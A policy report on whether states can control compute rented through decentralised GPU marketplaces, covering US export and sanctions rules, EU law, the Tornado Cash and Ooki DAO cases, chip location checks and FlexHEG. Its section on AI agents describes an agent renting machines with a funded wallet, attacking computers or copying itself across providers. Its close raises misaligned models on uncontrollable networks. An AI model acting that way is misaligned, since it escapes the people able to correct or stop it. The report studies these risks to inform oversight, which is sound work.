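The main identity checks in force apply at the crypto exchanges where customers buy tokens. US law requires these exchanges to identify their customers, and EU law requires them to pass on information about the sender and recipient of each transfer. Someone using an anonymous wallet on Akash may therefore have bought their tokens from an exchange that has a copy of their passport.

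The provider can't see that passport, but an investigator may be able to get the exchange's records. Those records are more useful for tracing a customer afterwards than for refusing them beforehand. They don't help if the customer got the tokens another way, for example as payment for work.

### Europe's two rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

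None of these duties falls on the compute providers, who don't have to count FLOP or ask what a customer is training. The developer already has the figures. The threshold applies to all the compute used to train the model, so splitting the work among several providers doesn't reduce the total.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. If Covenant AI offered the model in the EU, it would therefore probably have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. INTELLECT-1 took about 6×10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 figure.

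The Digital Services Act affects machine owners more directly, because it counts cloud computing as hosting. A provider that stores and runs programs for customers in the EU is probably a hosting service, even if it has only one computer. It has no general duty to monitor customers, but it must have a way to receive reports of illegal material. It can lose its protection from liability if it learns of such material and doesn't act promptly.

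A host must also give clear reasons when it suspends a customer over illegal material or a breach of its terms. Akash's "unspecified" closure code would not be enough. The duty applies only if the host has the customer's electronic contact details, and it is uncertain whether a wallet address counts. Dispersed has customers' email addresses, so its foundation probably has to explain such suspensions to European customers, even though its terms let it disable access without notice.

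The Digital Services Act is of limited use for AI policy. A training run isn't illegal material just because it is large, so the Act gives a host no reason to refuse one for its size.

### China's rules on the customer's side

Chinese law can also restrict a customer who rents abroad. A company that wants to send large amounts of personal data to a foreign machine may first need a security assessment or an approved contract. Chinese regulators have treated cryptocurrency trading services as illegal since September 2021, which makes it harder to buy the tokens that Akash and Golem use. Neither rule prohibits renting foreign computing, and a company that trains on non-sensitive public data and pays by card could avoid both problems.

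### Who has to know what

| Rule in force | Who must comply | What they need to know | Can they know it on a marketplace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US November 2026 rule | Exporters, and owners of data centres outside the United States | Customers' headquarters and ultimate parents, and total TPP supplied | Dispersed could ask; Akash and Golem providers usually see no company name |
| US sanctions | Americans, including providers and website operators | Whether the customer is listed, owned by listed people or in an embargoed place | Partly, on the Console and Dispersed; rarely, with an unknown wallet |
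| EU sanctions | People and companies in the EU | Whether there is reasonable cause to suspect a sanctioned customer | Much the same, but honest ignorance can be a defence |
| EU AI Act | The model's developer | Total FLOP used in training | Yes, the developer has the records |
| EU Digital Services Act | The hosting service | Whether a report of illegal material is well founded | Often, because the provider can inspect the program |

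### A restricted customer rents eight chips

Suppose a Shanghai company that makes warehouse robots wants to rent eight H100s in Germany for a week. On the Akash Console it would pay about $3,670 at November 2026 prices. Overclock Labs would have the company's card details and could see that it connects from China, but the German provider would see only the Console's managed wallet.

Probably nobody has broken any of these rules. The provider has kept the chips, so it has not exported them to a Chinese company. Eight H100s are 1% of the November threshold. The company isn't on a sanctions list. Training on eight chips for a week would use about 2×10^21 FLOP, far below the AI Act's threshold.

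If the company uses its own wallet instead, Overclock Labs has no part in the rental and the provider knows less about its customer. The rental is still lawful, because none of these rules prohibits anonymous renting in itself.

The answer changes if the company wants 1,000 H100s from one German data centre. The owner now needs a licence if it knows where the customer has its headquarters. If the order came through a website, the website's operator might know this while the owner didn't. The owner could then argue that it didn't know, and the operator could argue that it never transferred a chip. BIS might accuse an operator that knew the facts of helping the owner break the rule, but how far this liability extends is unsettled. If the customer used an anonymous wallet, the dispute would be over whether such a large order should have made the owner suspicious.

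Now suppose the customer is in Tehran and wants only eight chips. If it uses the Console, Overclock Labs has probably broken US sanctions, even if the customer lied about its location. The customer may also be liable for causing the violation. The German provider isn't American, so it may have broken no law unless the customer is on an EU sanctions list or a more specific EU restriction applies.

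If the customer in Tehran uses its own wallet and leases from an American provider, that provider has probably broken US sanctions without knowing who the customer was. If the provider is German, the lease may have no American party. Validators still have to record the lease, and the law on their responsibility is unsettled.

| Customer and machines | Through the Console | Through its own wallet |
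|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, eight H100s in Germany | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| Shanghai, 1,000 H100s in one German data centre | The owner needs a licence if it has knowledge; the operator's position is unsettled | The same for the owner, with more argument over what it should have suspected |
| Tehran, eight H100s in Germany | Overclock Labs probably breaks US sanctions | No clear breach of US sanctions by the German provider |
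| Tehran, eight H100s in the United States | Overclock Labs and the provider probably break US sanctions | The provider probably does |

An unlawful rental is therefore still unlawful when the renter uses a wallet. But the company that could most easily have noticed the problem is no longer involved, and legal responsibility can fall on a machine owner who had little chance of spotting it. This is bad for enforcement and rather unfair to the owner.

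### Where Chinese companies actually rent

The large documented rentals went through ordinary data centres and cloud companies. Rogelberg reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that China gets about 13% of its remote access to American AI chips from machines in the United States. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The group expected it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000, but even 10,000 is about 40 times the number of GPUs on Akash in June.

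This renting is legal, so it is not evidence of evasion. Some of it may not support Chinese AI development, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. If he is right, it is odd to require a licence for a large rental in Germany but not for the same rental in Texas. One reason for the difference may be that the US government can monitor machines at home more easily. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested that this was why Chinese companies probably preferred to rent in third countries.

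The best-known suspected case of diversion also involves a conventional business, Megaspeed of Singapore. American officials suspect it of funnelling Nvidia chips to China, and Rogelberg puts the chips' value at $7.5 billion or more. That is more than 2,000 times what customers spent on Akash in 2025.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a restricted customer renting AI chips through Akash, Golem or Render, though an anonymous rental might never be discovered. The difference in size is better evidence that these marketplaces are not a major route. They could become one if the November rule pushes smaller Chinese customers towards suppliers below the threshold, but for now those customers can rent far more from an ordinary American cloud company without breaking the rule.

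### When the customer is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Once someone gives it a funded wallet, it can order a machine on Akash and keep the escrow funded. The provider sees the same kind of wallet address as it would for a person.

Sanctions and export rules depend on facts such as residence, ownership and headquarters, which an agent doesn't have, so the provider would need to know which person or company the agent is acting for. An identity check can connect the wallet to someone who is responsible for the agent's conduct and able to stop it.

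Knowing who owns an agent matters most if the agent starts attacking other computers or copying itself to new machines. A provider can close its own lease, but it can't warn the owner if it doesn't know who that is. It also can't tell other providers which of the wallets they serve belong to the same agent. An identity check when someone opens an account wouldn't show whether a person or an agent placed each later order, so the account holder would have to accept responsibility for both kinds of order.

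## Whom can a state compel when no single company runs the marketplace?

A state can compel anyone it can identify who lives, does business or keeps property within its jurisdiction, and every decentralised marketplace depends on such people. The effect of an order would vary a lot between marketplaces. An order to Render's foundation could remove a customer from every machine on Dispersed, but a state might have to reach many separate machine owners, some of them abroad, to do the same on Akash or Golem.

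### What an order to each party could achieve

| Who receives the order | How easily can a state find them? | What could the order achieve? | What could the customer still do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine owner | Easily in a data centre, less so at home | Stop a job, refuse a wallet, hand over data | Rent from another owner |
| Interface company | Easily | Close accounts and hand over customer records | On Akash, return with their own wallet |
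| Foundation | Easily, because it has registered directors | On Dispersed, exclude the customer from every machine | Leave for another marketplace |
| Developers | Usually easily, if a company employs them | Stop maintenance, or release software with new restrictions | Use an older version or someone else's copy, if the network still accepts it |
| Validators | Often easily, because many advertise for stake | Leave a wallet's transactions out of their blocks | Wait for another validator, or open a new wallet |
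| Large token holders | With difficulty, unless an exchange or company holds the tokens | Vote for a change in the rules | Carry on until the change takes effect |

An order to stop something is much easier to carry out than an order to build something. Overclock Labs could close a Console account within minutes, but making Akash's ledger reject a wallet would take new code, a token vote and the validators' cooperation. American courts have not settled how far a government can force programmers to write software.

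Sometimes a state will want information more than a shutdown. Overclock Labs has Console customers' card details, and the owner of an ordinary machine can usually read the data on it. A court could order the owner to copy a customer's files while leaving the program running, and the customer might never find out.

### Finding the machines

Each provider's entry on Akash's public ledger shows a wallet address, the hardware and region the provider advertises, and the web address of its server, which customers' software uses to connect. It also shows an email address and website if the provider supplies them, but it doesn't require a legal name or street address. The server's web address leads to an IP address, and the hosting or internet company behind that normally knows who pays the bill.

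A provider can hide its server behind a service that forwards traffic. An investigator could often still find the server by leasing a machine from the provider and running a short program on it that connects to the investigator's own server, which would record where the connection came from. Akash has so few providers that one person could test most of them in a day or two for very little money. The test would fail if a provider had also disguised its outgoing connections.

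The same method is harder to use on Golem because of the default allowlist, and Golem has no ledger of leases to search. But anyone who runs a relay can see the internet addresses of the machines that connect to it, so an order to one relay's owner could reveal the addresses of many machines.

On Dispersed, the foundation has the owners' applications, so a state wouldn't need to do any of this investigation. Overclock Labs has similar records for Homenode.

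### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

The nearest legal precedents come from decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain provide financial services. None of the cases below concerned compute, so they are only a rough guide.

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which hides who is paying whom on the Ethereum blockchain. Suppose five people each put 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, into the same pool. Each gets a secret key and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new wallet. Anyone can see the five deposits and the five withdrawals, but not which withdrawal matches which deposit.

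Smart contracts run the pools without human help. The developers could originally change this code, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to alter the pools, remove them or stop anyone from using them.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), put the amount laundered since 2019 at more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Prosecutors later cited more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, so the Treasury's total probably included lawful transactions.

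Six users of the mixer sued the Treasury. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. A district court sided with the Treasury, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in an opinion by Judge Willett (2024).

The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, so they weren't property. The Treasury argued that the pools were at least contracts or services, which its regulations also count as property. The court replied that a contract needs two parties and that the pools had no second party. It considered the code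 a tool for providing a service, not a service.

The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine. Willett pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it, while nobody could shut down the pools. Even under sanctions, they had kept working for anyone with an internet connection, including the North Koreans. The appeals court acknowledged that this was a real problem and left it to Congress.

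In January 2025 a Texas court ordered the Treasury to reverse its sanctions on Tornado Cash, according to The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash*, and the Treasury removed it from the list on 21 March. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* quotes the official reason, a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers, notes in *US v. Storm* that the Treasury called the removal discretionary, which could leave room for new sanctions.

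When the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash's code, its sanctions office kept Roman Semenov, one of the mixer's three founders, on the list (OFAC, 2025). The mixer is still in use. In *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, Barrington (2026) reported in November 2026 that a thief had begun sending tens of millions of dollars through it.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

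American prosecutors had meanwhile charged Semenov and another founder, Roman Storm, who lives in Washington state. Storm was accused of conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. He asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the charges. According to Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*, she refused to accept at that stage that he was "being prosecuted merely for writing code". She also ruled that a service can be a money transmitting business even if it never holds its customers' funds, according to L33tz's *Tornado Cash*.

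In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, emphasises what the founders did besides programming. They paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and made more than $12 million, and Storm knew criminals were using it.

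Part of the dispute was about the website, which people with enough technical skill could bypass by using the pools directly. In court papers that The Rage quotes, prosecutors compared Storm to a getaway driver who says the bank robbers could have taken the bus. They also dismissed a safeguard on the website as "window dressing", because sanctioned users could still get in another way.

Both arguments could cause trouble for Overclock Labs. If it served a sanctioned customer on the Console, it couldn't easily defend itself by saying that the customer could have used Akash with their own wallet. And even if it screened Console customers carefully, a prosecutor could still point out that the screening didn't cover other Akash customers. That criticism would be rather unfair if the company had no power over them.

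Storm asked for an acquittal in September 2025, and the judge had not ruled by late August 2026. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a second trial on the two unresolved charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison, is due to start on 26 April 2027. Storm also awaits sentencing on his conviction, which carries a maximum of five years.

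Storm's lawyers have pointed to a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its service. If that reasoning extends beyond copyright, it could also help people who rent out computers or write marketplace software. Prosecutors would presumably answer that Storm knew much more about particular crimes than an internet provider normally does.

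Storm's conviction doesn't apply directly to compute, because renting out a GPU doesn't require a money transmitter's licence. The unresolved sanctions charge matters more, because if a second jury convicts him of it, someone who knowingly maintains a marketplace's website for sanctioned customers would have more reason to fear prosecution.

Developers' groups think even the existing conviction goes too far. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* quotes the DeFi Education Fund's warning that it would allow the prosecution of "any software developer whose code is later misused by third parties". The warning overstates the prosecutors' case, which depended on what Storm ran, knew and earned. But many developers also run a website or take a fee, and it isn't clear how much of that would be enough to convict them. In February 2026 members of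 both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions.

### Ooki DAO and the people who vote

Ooki DAO ran software that let people bet on digital currencies with borrowed money. The software was first run by a company, bZeroX, which held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021 the company gave control to its token holders, organised as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, sued the DAO in September 2022, alleging that the founders had transferred control to escape regulation.

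Ooki DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the court papers. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the regulator asked to deliver them through its website's help chat box and discussion forum, and the judge allowed it. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* reported that about 1,200 addresses held the token and that the DAO counted 103 members.

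In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, roughly like a club that has never registered as a company. Because the law counts an association as a person, the CFTC could sue it. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so Judge William Orrick ruled against it by default on 8 June 2023. He found that token holders controlled the keys, and through them the software.

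He imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned further violations and ordered the removal of the website. McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, said the order also covered companies that provided the DAO with web hosting or its domain name. That was probably the most practical part, because a hosting company could take down the website without any token holder's help, while the penalty had to be paid by someone who controlled the DAO's money.

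The judgment is a fairly weak precedent. The judge had to assume that the CFTC's properly stated factual claims were true, and nobody defended Ooki itself, although several outside groups argued that a DAO isn't an association.

The Ooki DAO judgment also left unclear whether individual voters could be held liable. It did not make any member personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, but the CFTC had separately held the founders liable, as members, for the DAO's debts. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* says the court did not make clear who counts as a member for this purpose. Someone who bought tokens as an investment and never voted would have a better defence than someone who voted on every upgrade.

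Akash's token holders vote on software and spending, so an American court could plausibly treat them as an association too. They control a community pool from which they could pay a penalty. But suing them would be a slow way to cut off one customer. A court could act more easily against Render, because it has a foundation to target.

### Can somebody change the marketplace?

Tornado Cash and Ooki both ran on Ethereum and had voting tokens. Ooki's voters could change or pause the trading software, while Tornado Cash's voters could change only optional features around the pools. A court can order people to use a power they have, but not one they have permanently given up.

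| System | Who can change it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash's pools | Nobody | Nobody, short of halting Ethereum |
| Ooki's trading software | Token voters, through the keys | Token voters, by pausing trading |
| Akash | Developers, token holders and validators together | Validators with over a third of the voting power can halt the ledger; each provider can stop its own jobs |
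| Golem | Golem Factory writes updates, which each owner installs | Each owner can stop their own machine |
| Dispersed | The foundation | The foundation |

All three marketplaces are therefore maintained services, although no single party can shut down Akash or Golem. Willett noted that developers could comply with sanctions on changeable contracts by disconnecting them. The court didn't decide whether the Treasury could lawfully sanction such contracts, so *Van Loon* gives these marketplaces little protection, but it doesn't establish that sanctions on them would succeed.

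The organisations behind these marketplaces also answer to different governments. Overclock Labs and OTOY are American companies, Golem Factory is Swiss, and Render's foundation is in the Cayman Islands. An American court could compel the first two directly. For the others, it might have to ask foreign authorities for help or act against their American suppliers and providers.

Akash could become more like Tornado Cash after its planned move to Solana. Whoever holds a Solana program's upgrade authority can give it up permanently, after which nobody can change the program. If Akash did this with its marketplace program, a state could not force anyone to add a blocklist, but nobody could fix a bug that let thieves empty the escrow either.

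A compute marketplace depends on maintenance much more than a mixer does. Tornado Cash's pools only take in and pay out fixed amounts of currency, while Akash's developers must support new GPUs, fix security flaws and keep the providers' software working. If a state forced all of them to stop, running jobs would continue, but the marketplace would probably become steadily less safe and useful unless other programmers took over.

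### Are physical machines easier to police?

Every compute job needs a machine that somebody can switch off. An Akash provider is much like the vending machine's owner, who has a physical asset, sets a price and can refuse service. Tornado Cash's pools were freed from sanctions on the argument that they were not property, but a GPU plainly is property, so that argument would not protect the machine or its owner. Ethereum's many computers each keep a copy of the pools, while a typical Akash job runs on a single provider's machine and stops when that provider switches it off.

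This makes it easier to police individual machines, but not necessarily the customers who rent them. For example, a court in California might order a local provider to stop a chatbot that writes malware and runs on one GPU. The provider could close the lease within seconds, but a customer who had kept a copy of the program elsewhere could ask for new bids, receive some within two minutes and soon be running it again on a machine in Germany. American investigators would then need help from the German authorities, which could take weeks or months, and by then the customer may have moved again.

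The ledger helps the investigators if the customer is careless. A customer who keeps the same wallet leaves a public record of each new provider. Even if the customer switched to a new wallet, investigators could link the two jobs by the manifest's hash, unless the customer had changed a setting.

A state could instead order every provider in its territory to refuse the program. The order wouldn't reach providers abroad, who may be doing nothing illegal under their own law. Providers at home would also struggle to comply, because the customer can disguise the program. Enforcement is much easier when a central company runs the network. Salad's network, for example, has far too many machines for officials to visit one by one, so they would have to go through Salad.

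Seizing machines can also hurt bystanders, because a server with eight GPUs may be running programs for several customers, and taking it away stops them all. An order to end one lease is fairer, but the provider has to cooperate and must not warn the customer.

The physical argument is much stronger for large jobs, because someone training a model on dozens of H100s can't easily replace them. On Akash, Overclock Labs arranged the contracts for many of the suitable GPUs, so an order to Overclock could disrupt such a run more than orders to dozens of people with gaming computers.

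## Which restrictions could still be enforced, and should they be?

A state can restrict large AI jobs without a marketplace's cooperation by controlling the sale of chips and regulating whoever owns a lot of them. Small jobs are much harder to restrict. A website can check its customers' identities, but on Akash and Golem a customer can avoid the check by not using the website.

| Measure | Does it need a marketplace operator? | What gets past it? | Status in December 2026 |
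|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chip sales | No | Chips already sold, smuggled chips, some rentals | In force, and Congress may tighten it |
| Location checks in chips | No | Remote use of a chip that stays where it should be | In a defence bill before Congress |
| Programmable rules in chips (FlexHEG) | No | Every chip made without them | Research proposal |
| Duties on machine owners | No, though an operator may know more about the customer | Jobs split among owners, and owners abroad | In force for some large data centres outside the United States |
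| Identity checks at interfaces | Yes | Customers with their own wallets, and borrowed names | No general requirement |

### Controlling who can buy chips

The US export control agency, BIS, can refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers. Only a few companies make these chips, so officials can watch the first sale far more easily than thousands of later rentals. A provider who can't buy an H100 can't rent one out on Akash, Golem or Dispersed, whatever software those marketplaces use.

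Training methods such as DiLoCo haven't made these controls pointless. Kryś and colleagues point out that they let developers spread their chips across sites but don't reduce the number of chips needed. They suggest that regulators also consider the speed of a GPU's memory and the networking equipment inside each server. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites, but the GPUs within a site still exchange data constantly, so slow connections there would slow the whole training run.

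Sales controls do not restrict chips that owners already have. They also do little to restrict renting, although the November 2026 rule now covers large rentals outside the United States.

The controls lose chipmakers sales and make lawful buyers wait for licences. The rules also change often. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster. A small owner deciding whether to spend $200,000 on a server may find this uncertainty harder to bear than a large cloud company does.

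China objects to the controls too. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its response in July, when US lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing has an obvious interest in the outcome, but tighter controls could encourage Chinese companies to build more of their own chips, which would be harder for Washington to restrict.

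Those three measures now have a good chance of becoming law. Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. One measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Sales of the older H200 to Chinese buyers are currently allowed case by case.

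A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Another measure, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machinery to China. This would limit supply at an even earlier stage of production, though former White House official Chris McGuire said lawmakers had softened it.

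### Checking where a chip is

The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would help BIS find out whether a chip has left the country where it is supposed to be. Before exporting a chip, manufacturers would have to include a way to verify its location. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

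One way to estimate a chip's location is to have a server send it a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* quotes the engineer Tim Fist, who thinks this could identify the country a chip is in.

The method works because a signal can't travel faster than light. In an optical cable it covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it must be within about 600 km, in Singapore or parts of Malaysia or Indonesia. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 45 milliseconds. Using servers in several places could narrow down the chip's location.

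A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean a bad connection. A smuggler could cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and having a computer in Singapore reply with it, so the system depends on keeping the key safe inside the chip.

The Act does not require this method. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would have a year to impose a requirement on exported chips. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is fair, though the department could fix the problem in its rules. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns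 for the Act, says audits would protect machines that owners deliberately keep offline.

### Is Nvidia's location software ready?

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a chip-monitoring tool, in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The tool probably couldn't do so by itself, because smugglers have no reason to use a monitoring tool meant for honest customers.

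The industry disagrees about whether compulsory tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review, the source for Newsroom America's report.

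According to the Center for AI Safety, Nvidia has described location software as "technically feasible to develop", and prototypes already work on H100s. This makes it hard to argue that the idea is impossible. It is less clear how well the software would resist owners who try to fool it, because a prototype run by cooperative owners doesn't test that.

The Act would do little to restrict rentals. If a company in Shanghai uses an Akash provider's H100 in Germany, the chip correctly reports that it is in Germany. The March version covers only chips sent to, or transferred within, a foreign country, so it would also not apply to an American owner who bought chips in the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that an earlier draft excluded consumer hardware. If the final law does the same, it will not cover most of the gaming cards on these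 marketplaces.

The technology could still be useful to marketplaces. A fake GPU has no key to sign an answer with, so a check like this could have caught many of the fake machines on io.net with less computation than running a heavy job on each one.

The main drawback would be weaker security. Software that responds to outside queries gives attackers another way in, and the draft that CSIS describes would have required the Commerce Department to guard against this. The draft also did not require a "kill switch", and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

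Foster's original plan would have stopped chips from starting up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported before the Act's introduction. He now intends to propose licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a system that would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would be a far greater power than finding a chip, because whoever issued the licences could withhold capacity from an owner on any marketplace, or from someone using their own machine at home.

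### Building rules into the chip

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The manufacturer would put the AI chip, its memory and a second, secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could block or encrypt it according to a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would erase its secrets and burn out tiny fuses, permanently disabling itself.

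The rules could limit the total FLOP in a training run, or require a current licence for jobs above a certain size. A customer training a very large model would need permission, but one fine-tuning a small model would notice no difference. Marketplace operators would not have to take part, because the rules would still apply when a chip changed owners.

FlexHEG could also make it harder to split a large run among several owners. The customer would have to move the model's weights between machines, and the secure processors could encrypt the weights so that only other FlexHEG chips could use them. Those chips could apply the same limits. No marketplace or machine owner can now enforce limits across a split run, because each sees only part of the job.

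A lot depends on who writes the rules. Petrie and colleagues want each update to be signed by an agreed number of parties, perhaps chosen through an international process. If seven of ten governments had to sign, one government could not impose a rule alone, but any four could block a change. The chips might also have to install an update every three months or stop working, so the signatories could cut everyone off by refusing to sign any updates.

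The proposal partly addresses this. An owner could always return to a basic set of rules, which might limit only how many chips can work together. An owner with few chips would then keep a working machine even if the signatories disagreed or demanded something intolerable. The designs would also be public, and the chips would send information only with the owner's permission.

The system would not affect chips people already own, or chips from a manufacturer that refused to take part. It also might not stop a dangerous model that needs very little computing. Petrie and colleagues thought the system was feasible but weren't sure how secure it could be or how much it would reduce performance, and they expected development to take several years. They described an effort to build a demonstration unit for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The unit would not meet their full security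 requirements.

The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act doesn't require this much. A false alarm that destroyed an expensive chip would also be a serious problem for someone who had borrowed to buy it. FlexHEG is worth researching, but governments can't rely on it yet.

### Putting duties on machine owners

A government could require anyone with a large number of AI chips to register, keep records of big jobs and respond to lawful orders. The owner knows how many GPUs a customer used and for how long, even if the customer is anonymous and the marketplace has no operator. Akash's public ledger already records much of this, while owners on Golem would have to keep their own records.

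The November 2026 rule already makes large data centres outside the United States investigate who their customers are. A general record-keeping duty could be simpler because it would require measurements instead of a judgement about each customer. But customers can avoid it by dividing a job among owners or moving it to a country without such a duty.

Small owners would need an exemption, as with the identity rule proposed in 2024, and their records would do little to help find a large training run. A threshold of several hundred H100s would exempt them and still cover the owners who can support such a run alone.

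### How much can the United States make owners reveal?

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that the US Constitution allows the government to collect basic measurements but may prevent it from looking inside customers' jobs. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict private companies, but a cloud company could count as the government's agent if it examined customers' data only because officials had told it to.

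American courts have often held that people lose some of their privacy when they give information to a business. Lu thinks this could let the government obtain usage figures, which the cloud company needs to run its service anyway. Encrypted files are different, because the customer has taken steps to stop even the company from reading them. Customers who agree to terms of service don't necessarily give up that privacy, especially if the terms are vague.

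The First Amendment could protect the companies themselves, because it limits the government's power to force people to speak and Lu argues that computer code is a form of expression. The law would probably let the government require a company to report how long a training run lasted, but not force it to write software that decrypts customers' data.

Lu's main example is the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule, which did not explain how cloud companies should judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks. To do so, they might have had to examine the model or its training data. A rule based only on the size of a job would avoid much of this problem.

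The argument fits Amazon, Microsoft and Google better than a marketplace where strangers rent out their machines, because all three companies offer encryption and promise to limit their access to customers' data. The owner of an ordinary Akash machine can usually read what is on it, so a customer who takes no precautions would have a weaker claim to privacy. Akash's experimental confidential-computing option and Dispersed's ban on providers looking at job data might strengthen their customers' claims.

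These are predictions, since no court has had to decide whether such a rule would be lawful. The argument that code is speech could also help a company such as Overclock Labs resist a court order to write a blocklist, but it would be much weaker against an order to close an existing account.

### Checking identities where customers sign up

An identity check at an interface works only if customers can't bypass the interface, so it would be fairly effective on Dispersed but much less so on Akash. Even a thorough check can miss which company a customer works for, and some people may pay someone else to open an account. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on identity checks was moving too slowly to deal with split training runs.

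Honest customers would bear most of the burden. They would have to trust another company with their documents, and people without suitable documents could lose access. A strict check on the Console might also push customers towards anonymous wallets, so investigators could have fewer names than before.

Checking identities only for large orders would reduce these burdens. Suppose a marketplace let anyone rent up to eight H100s without an identity check. A student could still fine-tune a model without proving their identity. But a developer who wanted to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year would need about 790 H100s, and so 99 accounts, each renting eight chips without a break. That would be awkward to organise and fairly easy to notice, and linking so many sites would also slow the run.

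McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That could bring the United States closer to a general requirement, but the effect would depend on which chips and customers the department covered, and on whether it held the machine owner or the website responsible.

### The case for being able to stop an AI system

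Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, whom Kryś and colleagues cite, argue that governments should keep the option of shutting down powerful AI models. A model might be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, or people might use it to cause serious harm. If it runs on a network that nobody controls, victims and officials may have no one to hold responsible and no obvious way to stop it.

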